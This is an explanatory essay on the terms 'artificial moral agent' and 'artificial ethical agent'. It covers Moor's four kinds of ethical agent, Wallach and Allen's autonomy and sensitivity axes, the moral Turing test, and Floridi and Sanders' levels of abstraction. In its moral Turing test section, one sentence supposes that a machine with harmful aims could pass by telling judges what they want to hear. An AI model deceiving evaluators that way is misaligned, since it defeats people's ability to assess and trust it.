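# Artificial ethical agents and artificial moral agents: what the terms mean and why definitions matter

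## Moral agent, ethical agent, and how the terms came to be interchanged

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a robot or software system with some moral capacity. Researchers disagree about which capacity a machine needs to qualify. Some require only that it reliably avoid harmful behaviour. Others require that it weigh moral considerations when it selects an action, or that people could fairly praise or blame it. Researchers also use "artificial ethical agent" in different ways. Some treat it as a synonym for AMA, while others reserve it for a machine that only meets ethical expectations of its behaviour.

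Both terms belong to machine ethics, the field that studies whether and how machines can have ethical capacities. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) distinguish machine ethics, which concerns how robots should behave, from the larger branch of AI ethics, which concerns how the people who develop and deploy robots should behave.

The choice of definition matters most after an accident. If a machine is described as a moral agent, some readers may think it shares the blame, while those who understand the term in a weaker sense will hold the manufacturer responsible.

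### What "agent" means in computing and in philosophy

In computing, even a very simple device can count as an agent. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) draws on Russell and Norvig's work on artificial intelligence, which defines an intelligent agent as anything that closes a loop from sensors to effectors without human intervention. A sensor registers something about the surroundings, and an effector changes something in them. The paper counts a mousetrap as an intelligent agent of the simplest type, since pressure on the trigger releases the trap, along with thermostats, cruise controls and the valve that refills a toilet tank. "Intelligent" is jargon here, as the paper admits, and using it this way doesn't imply that a device has a mind.

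AI systems now do far more than mousetraps, but the word still has roughly this meaning. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and they say that AI systems have some degree of it.

Philosophers can define "agent" just as broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is, in very general terms, a being with the capacity to act, and in the loosest sense anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it. Usually, though, philosophers use "agency" to mean the performance of intentional actions. On the standard conception, associated with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an event is somebody's action only if it is intentional under some description or if something intentional produced it. If you turn on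 a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because you meant to turn on the light. Acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. In this case, you turned on the light because you wanted to see and believed that the switch would help.

A thermostat switches on a boiler, but it is hard to find a description under which it does so intentionally. Most defenders of the standard theory hold that an agent must have internal states with the right content, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Daniel Dennett, however, holds that we may attribute such states to a system whenever this helps us predict what it will do. Other philosophers recognise a minimal agency that needs no mental representations. The two disciplines do differ over agency, then, but philosophers also disagree among themselves.

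Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a Canadian symposium where philosophers and AI researchers compared their uses of the word. One speaker, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, said that agency in the philosophical sense involves interacting with an environment, adapting to it, and pursuing one's own ends. He argued that AI agents do the first two, but that people assign their goals. Jeff Sebo preferred to drop the question of whether AI systems are "really" agents and distinguished three kinds of agency instead. Minimal agency is goal-directed and adaptive behaviour. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on those states and revise them in light of reasons. Questions about responsibility mainly concern intentional and rational agency. A mousetrap has neither of these, and the computing definition of an agent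 does not require them.

### Moral agents, moral patients and responsibility

Adding "moral" to "agent" brings in accountability. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma explains that a tree is not an agent because growing leaves is not an act. A dog is an agent because it performs acts, though it does not deliberate on reasons. A moral agent's behaviour is subject to moral standards, and the agent is therefore accountable under them. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* defines a moral agent in nearly the same way, as "an agent open to responsibility ascriptions".

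Agents of this kind can be held responsible because they have the capacities that blame presupposes. According to Himma, philosophers generally require two: free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. If somebody injects you with a drug that makes you helplessly angry, you don't freely choose what you do next, so we blame the person who injected you. We don't punish people whose psychosis keeps them from understanding the moral character of what they do, because they lack the second capacity. Himma also argues that both capacities presuppose consciousness, which is a far more contested claim.

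According to a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, we cannot infer moral responsibility from causal responsibility. Its example is young children, who cause all sorts of outcomes but lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. A toddler is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and an ordinary adult is both. People who hear of artificial moral agents often confuse the two ideas. The philosopher Colin Allen, who helped bring the term into use, said in an interview published as Allen (2010) in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that some listeners assume the topic must be whether robots deserve rights. That question is about moral patients, and a machine could meet a demanding specification of good behaviour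 without having any interests that anyone could harm.

### A floor cleaner at the top of the stairs

*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) gives an example that helps distinguish these ideas. A robot cleans the floors of a house with nobody steering it, while a toddler plays at the top of the stairs. The manufacturer has not managed to write software that would let it guarantee that the robot will never push a toddler down the stairs.

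To test whether the robot cleaner behaves as required, someone must first write a specification, which is a statement of the requirement precise enough to test. It might require the robot to stop when a person is within a metre of the stair edge and stay stopped until the person has moved away. Testers could put a doll at the top of the stairs, run the robot several hundred times and count how often it stops. If it stops every time, its behaviour conforms in those trials, whatever goes on inside it. A couple of cheap sensors might work as well as an elaborate program that represents children and injuries.

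An agent is answerable for what it does if it is appropriate to blame it when things go wrong and credit it when they go right. Trials with a doll cannot settle whether the cleaner is answerable, because that depends on which capacities answerability requires.

An agent can meet the requirement without being answerable for its conduct, or be answerable despite failing it, so good conduct is no evidence of answerability. A toaster that electrocutes its owner fails the requirement but is not answerable. As Dyrkolbotn and colleagues put it, the toaster "has not attempted murder, it has malfunctioned". An adult who carelessly knocks the toddler over also fails the requirement, but is answerable for that failure. When a cleaner only carries out its program, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues trace any blame to humans, such as the developers or the parents who left the machine unsupervised.

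*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* turns this tracing into a procedure. The procedure is to identify who or what supplied the rules a machine follows and, if the supplier was another machine, to repeat the step for that one, and so on. If every such chain reaches, after finitely many steps, a human outside the chain, the machine is not a moral agent and those humans hold all the responsibility. On this account, machine learning does not change this result, because the program that modifies the rules stays as its programmer wrote it.

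The paper rejects the idea that responsibility should fade when machines build other machines through thousands of generations. It argues that a mousetrap produced this way is no different from one made by hand, so its makers are hardly less responsible for it. This argument works for a known product but is less convincing when nobody could have predicted what the machines would produce. For those cases, the paper relies on the idea that whoever chooses to start an unpredictable machine takes responsibility for whatever it makes. Even if that is too harsh on the developers, it doesn't follow that the floor cleaner is to blame, because a harm may have no fully responsible party.

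People often mistake an answer about how a machine behaves for an answer about whether it can be held to account. The term "moral agent" makes this mistake easy, because philosophers generally use it for beings that can be held to account, while many engineers use it for machines that behave acceptably.

### Who coined "artificial moral agent", and what the A stands for

According to Allen, the idea for the first article came from a leading figure in artificial intelligence, who had listed topics on which philosophers could help. One was how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal. He was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, so he took the idea to an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner. He began with the technical question of whether a computer could compute what an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's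 prescribes. Allen and Varner wrote the article with Jason Zinser, and it appeared in 2000 as *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*.

The phrase "artificial moral agent" was therefore in print, in a title, by 2000. Later authors date it instead to *Moral Machines*, Allen's book with Wendell Wallach, which is cited as 2008 or 2009. Poulsen and colleagues say that Wallach and Allen coined the phrase in 2009. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) also credits Wallach, but expands AMA as "autonomous moral agent". The abstract of *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* correctly credits the earlier article, but gives the term as "automated moral agent". The misdating is a small error, and Allen co-wrote both works. The three expansions are a bigger problem because the adjectives attribute different properties to the agent.

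Himma and Allen use "artificial" differently. For Himma, it describes an origin. An artificial agent is one that intentional agents manufactured, and it has to satisfy the same criteria for agency as a natural one. For Allen, the word is more of a caution. He compares artificial sweeteners, which are not the same as sugars, and says that without the word we risk losing sight of our own role in shaping these systems. Critics feared that calling machines "agents" would help people disown the consequences of their technology. Allen answered that "artificial moral agent" creates a kind of dissonance, which might remind users not to overestimate the machine.

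That hope depends on the word "artificial". "Autonomous moral agent" contains no such dissonance and, if anything, sounds like a stronger claim than "moral agent". Berberich and Diepold do attach a strong claim to autonomy, arguing that the actions of these systems, unlike those of older artefacts, cannot be traced back to the developer, producer or user, so the systems have to do the ethical considering themselves. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* maintains that the actions can be traced back in this way. A reader who assumes that "AMA" means the same thing in both papers will miss that they disagree about who is responsible for a machine's actions.

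The meaning of "moral" also shifted from early on. According to a passage quoted in the 2015 paper, Allen, Varner and Zinser thought the ultimate objective of building an AMA should be "a morally praiseworthy agent", which, taken at face value, means one that deserves credit. Allen explained in the interview that by the time of *Moral Machines*, he and Wallach were asking how to make the machines that people were already building behave better, which he called a very practical question. They did not want to prejudge who or what has morality. The term "AMA" remained in use even though the aim had shifted considerably towards behaviour.

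### Reasons for writing "ethical" and reasons for writing "moral"

Few authors explain why they choose "ethical" or "moral". Cave and co-authors do in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), where they treat the words as synonyms because no distinction between them is uncontroversial. Papers that do distinguish the two support this claim, since they draw the distinction in opposite ways.

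Dyrkolbotn and colleagues choose "ethical" as the more modest word because, they note, many philosophers regard morality as a reflection of moral personhood. They want to discuss a special kind of rule-guided behaviour, not the distant prospect of machines as persons. They use "ethical" to refer to a concrete set of expectations about what the machine will do, not to an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. For example, a cleaning machine should not push toddlers down stairs, and one that meets this expectation is ethical to that extent.

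In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) treat "ethics" as the broader term and define it as rational reflection on moral behaviours. By that definition, calling the cleaner "ethical" would claim more than calling it "moral", because a machine can behave well without reflecting on anything. They then say that the words can be used interchangeably for their purposes, and write "morality" from there on because "this is the terminology of AMAs". Convention is a fair reason for choosing a word, but it means that readers can't learn from the adjective in the title what the machines can do. The paper also explicitly leaves aside the question of who is responsible for a machine's decisions.

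Authors also apply what was written about one term to the other. James Moor, whose four-part classification of machines is used in most of this literature, wrote of "ethical agents". In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he said he was not committed to any particular term, though he would call the field "robot ethics". Poulsen and colleagues and Vijayaraghavan and Badea apply his classification to AMAs as if it had been written about them. By contrast, *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* treats Moor's ethical agents as the topic of a parallel discussion, and applies its own conclusions there only where the two concepts intersect. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the term AMA altogether.

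Dyrkolbotn and colleagues chose "ethical" to stay clear of personhood, but the question of blame still arises when they describe a more capable cleaner that makes ethically sensitive choices about toddlers and stairs. If that cleaner pushes a child down, they write, it must have a good excuse, or else it has done something wrong. They say we can then begin to ask whether it is to blame, possibly as a proxy for a group of human stakeholders. By contrast, Susan and Michael Anderson, in their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, call a machine ethical if it can make and act on ethical decisions, but deny that it has the qualities that would make it morally responsible. They consider this an advantage because they want designers and builders to bear the blame.

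Take a single sentence, "The cleaner is an artificial moral agent", and read it under each convention.

| Convention | What the sentence then claims | Is the cleaner answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Moral agent" means an agent worthy of praise or blame (*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*) | People could rightly blame the cleaner for the toddler's fall | Yes, so the sentence is false of any cleaner we can expect to build |
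| "Moral" suggests personhood, "ethical" means rule-guided behaviour (Dyrkolbotn and colleagues) | The cleaner is something like a person; to say only that it meets expectations about toddlers, write "ethical agent" | Suggested by "moral", which is why they avoid the word |
| "Moral" has a purely functional sense, like "intelligent" in AI (Berberich and Diepold) | Near the toddler, the cleaner's conduct passes for that of a morally decent human | The sentence does not say, though they hold that its actions cannot be traced back to its makers or users |
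| "Moral" follows the established name (Vijayaraghavan and Badea) | The cleaner is a program that acts or decides in a "moral" way with a degree of autonomy | Left aside |
| "Moral" and "ethical" are synonyms (Cave and co-authors) | The same as "The cleaner is an artificial ethical agent" | The choice of adjective cannot tell us |

Some apparent disagreements in the field come from the differing usages in this table. According to one paper's title, artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies. Eight years later, Vijayaraghavan and Badea write that AI models involved in moral decision-making are called artificial moral agents. Their examples of such decisions include predicting whether offenders will reoffend and choosing treatment plans for patients, and courts and hospitals already had software for these tasks. Both papers can be right, because the first is about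 machines that deserve praise or blame and the second is about machines that take part in decisions with moral stakes.

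## Two scales of machine morality: Moor's, and Wallach and Allen's

Two schemes dominate the literature on sorting machines that do more than take part in decisions with moral stakes but don't deserve praise or blame. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in a 2006 paper. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, calls his list "almost canonical". Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen instead rated technologies on two axes in *Moral Machines*.

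### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor restated his list in Philosophy Now in 2009, mostly with examples of everyday machines. The weakest kind is the ethical-impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anybody intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar also qualify, because they reduce the need to exploit children as riders. Moor classifies the jockeys by the effects of using them, not by anything in their mechanism.

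Moor also imagines a program called the Goodman agent, which compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year. It orders 1997 and 1999 correctly but puts 2001 before 1999, because 01 is less than 99. According to Moor, the program was an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards, although its code had not changed.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount. It checks that the customer has the funds and often caps daily withdrawals. Moor describes these as designed reflexes and as a kind of built-in virtue. Machines can also have built-in vices. Moor calls a computer an implicit unethical agent when a virus has turned it into a "spam zombie" that sends junk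 email to large numbers of people.

To tell an implicit agent from a mere impact agent, we have to look at its design as well as its effects. The watch makes its owner punctual, but its designers didn't need to think about the ethics of keeping people waiting. Somebody put the balance check in a cash machine to prevent a particular wrong.

Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and decide what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor says they act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. The contrast goes back to Immanuel Kant, who distinguished doing what duty requires from doing it because duty requires it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. A cash machine also gives the correct amount, but it has no principle of honesty to apply to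 a new case. An explicit agent would have general principles and adjust or interpret them to fit the situation. Moor leaves open whether those principles would come from a hand-written program, a trained neural network or a process of simulated evolution.

Moor's examples of explicit agents come from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before acting, and Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, cannot kill a human even when ordered to. Moor doesn't think Asimov's laws would work well. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so it might require household robots to leave home and roam the world preventing accidents.

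Full ethical agents make ethical judgements as explicit agents do, but they also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. An explicit agent could judge every case as well as a wise human and still not be a full ethical agent, because it could lack these three features.

Moor thinks that research should aim at explicit agents, because implicit agents are too modest a goal and full agents may never exist. He also doubts that a machine needs consciousness or free will to make good ethical decisions. A chess computer has neither, yet it plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. He considers the lack of common sense a more serious obstacle, since ethics depends heavily on common sense and computers performed poorly in open, unpredictable settings when he was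 writing.

Writers differ on whether the ability to justify decisions separates full ethical agents from explicit ones. Moor says that both kinds can often give some justification for their judgements. The roboticist Alan Winfield, writing for Robohub, requires a full ethical agent to be able to account for its choices. Herzog lists the ability to justify actions as a mark of explicit agents. A machine that explains its decisions fluently therefore meets one of Winfield's conditions for full agency, but on Moor's account this brings it no closer to being conscious or free.

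### Wallach and Allen's two axes

Wallach, who studies the ethics of emerging technology at Yale, explained his scale to the student magazine Yale Scientific. It places all technology, from hand tools to imaginary sentient robots, on a continuum with two dimensions. Autonomy is what the technology can do. Ethical sensitivity, or sensitivity to values, concerns the inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither, but a thermostat has some of each because it registers temperature and can turn on a furnace or a fan.

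The thermostat is an odd example, because temperature is not in itself a moral consideration. A temperature of 12 degrees in a nursery matters a great deal to a baby, but a thermostat would respond the same way in an empty warehouse. Wallach recognises the general difficulty when he asks how a system could know that it is in a morally significant situation, which information bears on the decision, and whether it has considered enough.

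Machines with limited autonomy and sensitivity have what he calls operational morality. Their designers can generally anticipate the situations that will arise and program a response to each one, so the moral significance of the machine's actions lies entirely with the humans who design and use it. In Wallach's example, the designers of a robot that cares for elderly people can foresee that a patient may refuse medication, and can decide beforehand whether the robot should offer it again later or call a nurse. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* describes operational morality as a stage that grows out of ordinary engineering safety. Engineers who build a robot to cross a room without hitting the walls seldom aim to give it moral decision-making, but moral sensitivity in a limited context can be an extension of the same concern with control.

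Functional morality is the ability to make moral judgements when deciding what to do, without direct instructions from humans. It becomes important when designers can no longer predict what a machine will face. Suppose the patient refuses her pills because they make her dizzy, and her daughter tells the robot to hide them in her soup. If nobody wrote a rule for this, the robot would have to weigh the patient's wishes and the wrong of deceiving her against her health. Designers might give it principles from the top down or let it learn suitable responses from the bottom up. Wallach thinks they will ultimately need to combine the two.

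Full moral agency is at the far end of the scale. When Wallach spoke to a magazine, Google was still piloting its self-driving cars in Nevada, and he thought the most advanced machines had only operational morality.

In *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, Scheessele (2018) later gave functional morality a second use, as the threshold above which a human could have any moral obligation towards a machine. That claim is about moral patients and needs a separate argument.

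### Where the scales do not match

The two scales match only partly. A cash machine and an adult human fit the obvious pairing of implicit agents with operational morality, explicit agents with functional morality, and full agents with full moral agency, but other cases fit it less well. In the table, Moor classified the watch, cash machine, spam zombie and adult, and Wallach classified the hammer. The other placements follow from their definitions.

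| Case | Moor's kinds | Wallach and Allen's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer | An ethical-impact agent at most, if it is an agent at all | No autonomy and no sensitivity |
| Digital watch that keeps its owner punctual | Ethical-impact agent | Very little of either |
| Cash machine that checks the balance | Implicit ethical agent | Operational morality |
| Computer that a virus has turned into a spam zombie | Implicit unethical agent | Some autonomy; the scale has no stage for built-in vice |
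| Program that reasons about ethical dilemmas but only gives advice | Explicit ethical agent | High sensitivity, hardly any autonomy |
| Weapon that selects targets by their movement alone | Ethical-impact agent | High autonomy, low sensitivity |
| Adult human | Full ethical agent | Full moral agency |

Moor's single list leaves out autonomy, as the advice program and the weapon show. Moor is willing to count ethical advisers as robots, so a program that never acts on its conclusions can belong to his explicit kind. The weapon can kill people without supervision, yet it belongs to his lowest kind, alongside the watch. Someone deciding which machines to regulate first would learn more from the autonomy axis than from Moor's list.

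Moor's list is better for asking how a machine reaches its decisions. The boundary between implicit and explicit agents depends on what happens inside the machine, whereas Wallach's account of operational morality depends heavily on what its designers could foresee. As a result, a system that learns can fit one scale but not the other. Engineers might train a delivery robot on thousands of hours of street footage until it reliably gives way to people on crutches. They can't predict what it will do on every street, so it doesn't fit the description of operational morality. If it also makes no moral judgements, it doesn't have functional morality either. It is still an implicit agent on Moor's list, because its trainers built in consideration for people on crutches.

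The scales also differ on how a machine could become a full moral agent. Wallach says that robots gain moral agency as their autonomy and sensitivity increase, which makes full agency seem like the result of gradual improvement. Moor's full agents differ from explicit ones in metaphysical features, and he never suggests that enough ethical skill would produce those features. He also says that a machine can belong to more than one of his kinds, so they are probably not meant as successive stages.

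Moor's terms don't fit the convention, which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues follow, that "moral" is a more demanding term than "ethical". The most human-like agent on his list, the best known in the field, is a full *ethical* agent. Across the list, "ethical" can mean having consequences for people, containing a safeguard, reasoning about right and wrong, or judging as a conscious and free person does. When Wallach explained the list to a Carnegie Council audience, he spoke of "explicit moral agents" instead.

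### Objections to Moor's kinds

The philosopher Anthony Beavers rejects Moor's classification as human-centred. According to Herzog, he uses "moral agent" for any agent that "does the right thing morally, however determined", and "responsible moral agent" for one that is fully responsible and accountable. A cash machine would then be a moral agent whenever it paid out the correct sum, regardless of its inner life. These terms usefully separate good conduct from accountability, but they give "moral agent" a much weaker meaning than Himma does, since he treats accountability as part of the idea. Beavers's definition also has no obvious lower limit. Even a stair gate that protects a toddler would qualify if it counted as an agent.

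The criticism that Moor's list is human-centred applies mainly to its top category. He defines the other three without mentioning consciousness or free will, and he recommends one of them as the target for research.

Herzog thinks Beavers gives up too much. He makes the same complaint about Cave and co-authors, who replace Moor's list with "ethically aligned machines" and "machines capable of ethical reasoning". He thinks both proposals ignore an agent's interior, such as its intentions and emotional states. He admits that we can only observe what other people do and say, but argues that we use this to form a view of their character, which helps us predict how they will behave in new situations. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on a machine's past outputs. It doesn't show that the machine needs feelings, however, since engineers who understood its mechanism well enough could make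 the same kind of prediction.

Beavers also worries about what such redefinitions leave out. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, he observes that people who interpret thinking as computation have come to separate it from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. He writes that his phone may be smart, but he doesn't take that to mean it is wise.

Moor anticipated critics who would draw a "bright line" between full ethical agents and everything else. They could claim that only full ethical agents are agents at all, or that no machine could have the features that ethical agency requires. Moor rejects both claims. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, defends the first but does not dispute Moor's answer to the second. On this view, a machine that only models moral behaviour, or that people use in morally charged ways, is not an agent of any kind. A moral machine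 remains possible, but it would have to be a full moral agent.

Much of this dispute depends on what "agent" means. If agents have to act intentionally, Wandmacher has a strong case against calling the watch and the cash machine agents. In the computing sense, the cash machine is an agent, but an ordinary digital watch is still a doubtful case because it senses almost nothing around it. Moor could drop the word "agent" and speak of ethical-impact machines and implicitly ethical machines. He would keep his distinctions between them, but the names would no longer suggest that these machines are lesser versions of us.

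A broader objection is that the phrase "artificial moral agent" is philosophically illegitimate. Somebody has to choose which ethical principles to program and turn them into an algorithm, and even then, a procedure may not be able to capture moral reasoning. Moor responds to the worry about algorithms by arguing that people act ethically without an algorithm that tells them exactly what to do in every situation, and that a robot might have an equivalent of whatever procedure they do use. Computers in other areas often produce acceptable answers when no algorithm is available for finding the best one.

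This reply doesn't settle what it means to act *from* ethics. Kant's distinction depends on the agent's motive. Moor's explicit agent uses principles to choose its actions, but a critic can call this just a more elaborate way of acting in accordance with them. Moor suggests that we take what Dennett calls the "intentional stance" towards such machines and credit them with beliefs and desires, which he accepts we can do without believing that they really have them. That may be enough for an engineer who needs to predict a robot's choices, but it won't persuade a philosopher who thinks that moral action requires a moral motive.

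Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, keeps Moor's four types but argues that lawmakers also need to look at the relations between a system, its users and the institutions around it. For example, a hospital might use a language model to support clinical decisions. The model may produce a false recommendation in fluent prose, and a doctor may defer to it even though the hospital has made the doctor formally responsible for checking it. The same model would raise different questions about responsibility if somebody used it to draft birthday messages. Moor's types can't capture this difference because they describe only the system.

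To make the idea usable, Czyszczoń proposes a matrix of three factors and links each to duties in the European Union's AI Act: complexity to risk management, autonomy to human oversight, and predictability to requirements that people can interpret and trace the system's outputs. He acknowledges that the thresholds still need empirical work. A more basic problem is that these factors are largely properties of the machine, so the hospital's model and the birthday model could score the same on all three. The matrix improves on Moor's list for some regulatory purposes, but it leaves out much of the relational element that was meant to justify it.

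### The moral Turing test

None of these definitions includes a way to find out what kind of agent a given machine is. Moor suggests gathering evidence as we would about a person, by comparing a robot's decisions with those of humans or by asking it for justifications. He trusts justifications more because humans often disagree about the right decision. If a robot's justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, we could conclude that it was competent in that area. That wouldn't settle whether we should let it decide. You might reasonably prefer to choose your next meal yourself, even if a robot were competent to choose it.

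Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed a more formal test, the moral Turing test, in their 2000 article. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral Turing test restricts the conversation to morality. A machine could fail this test by answering better than people usually do, because the judge could then identify it. A comparative version avoids this problem by having judges compare the moral quality of what the human and the machine do or say. The machine passes if it is not judged worse than the human.

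Something like this may have happened in an experiment with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, researchers showed moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4 to a representative sample of 299 US adults. The participants, who didn't yet know the source of the evaluations, rated the model's moral reasoning above the humans' on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. These results were consistent with GPT-4 passing the comparative test. But when the researchers then asked participants to identify the source of each evaluation, the participants did so significantly better than chance.

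A good result of this kind is evidence that a system can produce moral evaluations that people respect. On Wallach and Allen's scale it would count towards sensitivity, but it doesn't measure autonomy, because the system only has to write. It also can't show that the system would act on its evaluations if somebody connected it to a robot. A machine with harmful aims could pass too, if it could work out what the judges wanted to hear.

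The test is weakest as evidence of full ethical agency. Herzog objects that a machine can pass by presenting an illusion of moral behaviour. Defenders can rightly answer that we also judge other people by their words and deeds, but we already have reason to assume that other people are conscious, and the test provides no such reason for a machine. It can't even conclusively establish explicit agency, since a program might reach its verdict in one way and compose a persuasive justification in another. Philosophers still disagree about how much the test is worth. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot published a paper in 2024 contrasting it with Turing's own test, and Bohn replied in 2025.

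A machine can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to how well it behaves. The robot floor cleaner would fail because it can't hold a conversation, however carefully it treated toddlers.

### Placing the floor cleaner

The cleaner's place on each scale depends on how its makers built it. Suppose first that it has sensors for dirt and walls but nothing designed to protect people. It could still knock a toddler down the stairs, so it is an ethical-impact agent in Moor's sense. On Wallach and Allen's axes, it has some autonomy because it steers itself around the house, but its ethical sensitivity is as low as the thermostat's because it detects a toddler only as an obstacle, if at all.

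Now the manufacturer adds a rule that the cleaner must stop when a person is within a metre of the stair edge. The cleaner becomes an implicit ethical agent with operational morality. The designers foresaw a danger and decided how the machine should respond, and the moral significance of its stopping lies with them and its users.

The manufacturer might instead train the cleaner on recordings from many homes until it keeps away from small children near any kind of drop. Moor would still have reason to call it an implicit ethical agent, because it has a safeguard but no ethical principles to interpret. It is harder to place on Wallach and Allen's scale. Its sensitivity has increased, and its designers can't predict its behaviour in every house, but avoiding a shape near an edge is not obviously a moral judgement.

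A more elaborate cleaner could simulate the likely results of each possible movement, estimate the harm to anyone nearby and choose the least harmful one. Winfield argues that a robot like this reasons about ethics, even though its harm-minimising rules are hard-coded and it cannot justify its choices afterwards. If he is right, the cleaner could count as an explicit agent. A stricter reader of Moor would also want it to resolve conflicts between principles, for example when it can only avoid the toddler by running into someone on crutches. If it could settle such cases without instructions, it would have functional morality as well. It would still not be a full agent on either scale, and if it knocked somebody down the stairs, Moor would advise treating it as the cause of the accident and repairing it.

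## Moral agency defined by observable behaviour: Floridi and Sanders

Moor's list is hard to apply when a machine can only be observed from outside, because it depends partly on how the machine reaches its decisions. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, then both at the University of Oxford, define a moral agent by its observable behaviour. They wanted to discuss the good and evil that software causes without first settling whether software has a mind, an approach they call "mind-less morality".

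Floridi and Sanders' definition of moral agency differs from what Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, calls the standard conception. On that conception, a moral agent can reason about right and wrong, other people expect it to behave morally, and it is responsible for what it does, but Floridi and Sanders require none of these.

### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of features that an observer considers when looking at a system. Formally, it is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a declared range of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. An example is room temperature in whole degrees.

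Floridi and Sanders explain the idea with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, remarks that "it" has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, notices that the engine isn't original and that the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, talks about running costs and the price of spare parts. They are probably discussing a car, and each describes it at a different level. If Delia considers all the features that Anne and Ben consider, her level is lower, or more concrete, than theirs because it includes the observables of both.

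The method comes from scientific modelling, where the modeller chooses variables that correspond to observable things and leaves out everything else. Some of its terminology comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify and analyse software. Its main rule is to state the level of abstraction before arguing about what something is. Turing did this when he proposed his test instead of a general definition of intelligence. Floridi and Sanders treat agency the same way, so they would not say whether something is an agent until somebody had named a level.

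### Interactive, autonomous and adaptable

At a given level, a system's state at any moment consists of the values of its observables. A transition is a change from one state to another, and transition rules determine which state comes next.

Floridi and Sanders begin at a very abstract level, where an agent is anything that initiates a change in its environment or exerts power on it. This definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake, so they add three criteria.

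Interactivity means that the system and its environment can act on each other. The system responds to a stimulus by changing state. Autonomy means that it can also change state without a stimulus, which requires at least two states. Adaptability means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so an observer can regard the system as learning from experience how to operate.

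Autonomy in this sense has little to do with self-government. If you could observe a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal, its acceleration would look like a change without a stimulus, and the car would count as autonomous even though a driver was controlling it.

Together, though, the three criteria are stricter than the computing definition of an agent. A mousetrap meets that definition because it senses and acts, but it fails the criteria because it never changes its rules. Fabio Fossa, in his part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, points out that the criteria are all quantitative and causal, which lets engineers use them without taking a position on minds.

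### A matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses

In 1961 the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers built a machine from 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. They called it the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or Menace. Each box stands for a position that Menace might face, and the coloured beads inside stand for the squares it could play in. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and plays in the matching square.

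After the game, the operator adjusts every box that Menace used. If Menace lost, the operator removes the bead played from each box. If it tied, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and if it won, with four.

Suppose a box holds four green beads and four red ones, so the chance of green is 1 in 2, and Menace plays green. If Menace wins, the box will hold seven green beads and four red, and the chance of green in that position rises to 7 in 11, or about 64 per cent. If it loses, the chance falls to 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent. After enough games, Menace stops making losing moves.

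Floridi and Sanders consider Menace at three levels. At one level, a spectator watches a single game and sees only the board after each move. Menace responds to its opponent, so it is interactive, and they call it autonomous because its choices appear undetermined from outside. But the spectator can't tell from one game whether experience changes how Menace chooses, so at this level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

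Someone who watches a whole tournament sees Menace's results improve and can infer statistically that the rule behind its moves has changed. Observed over this longer period, Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent.

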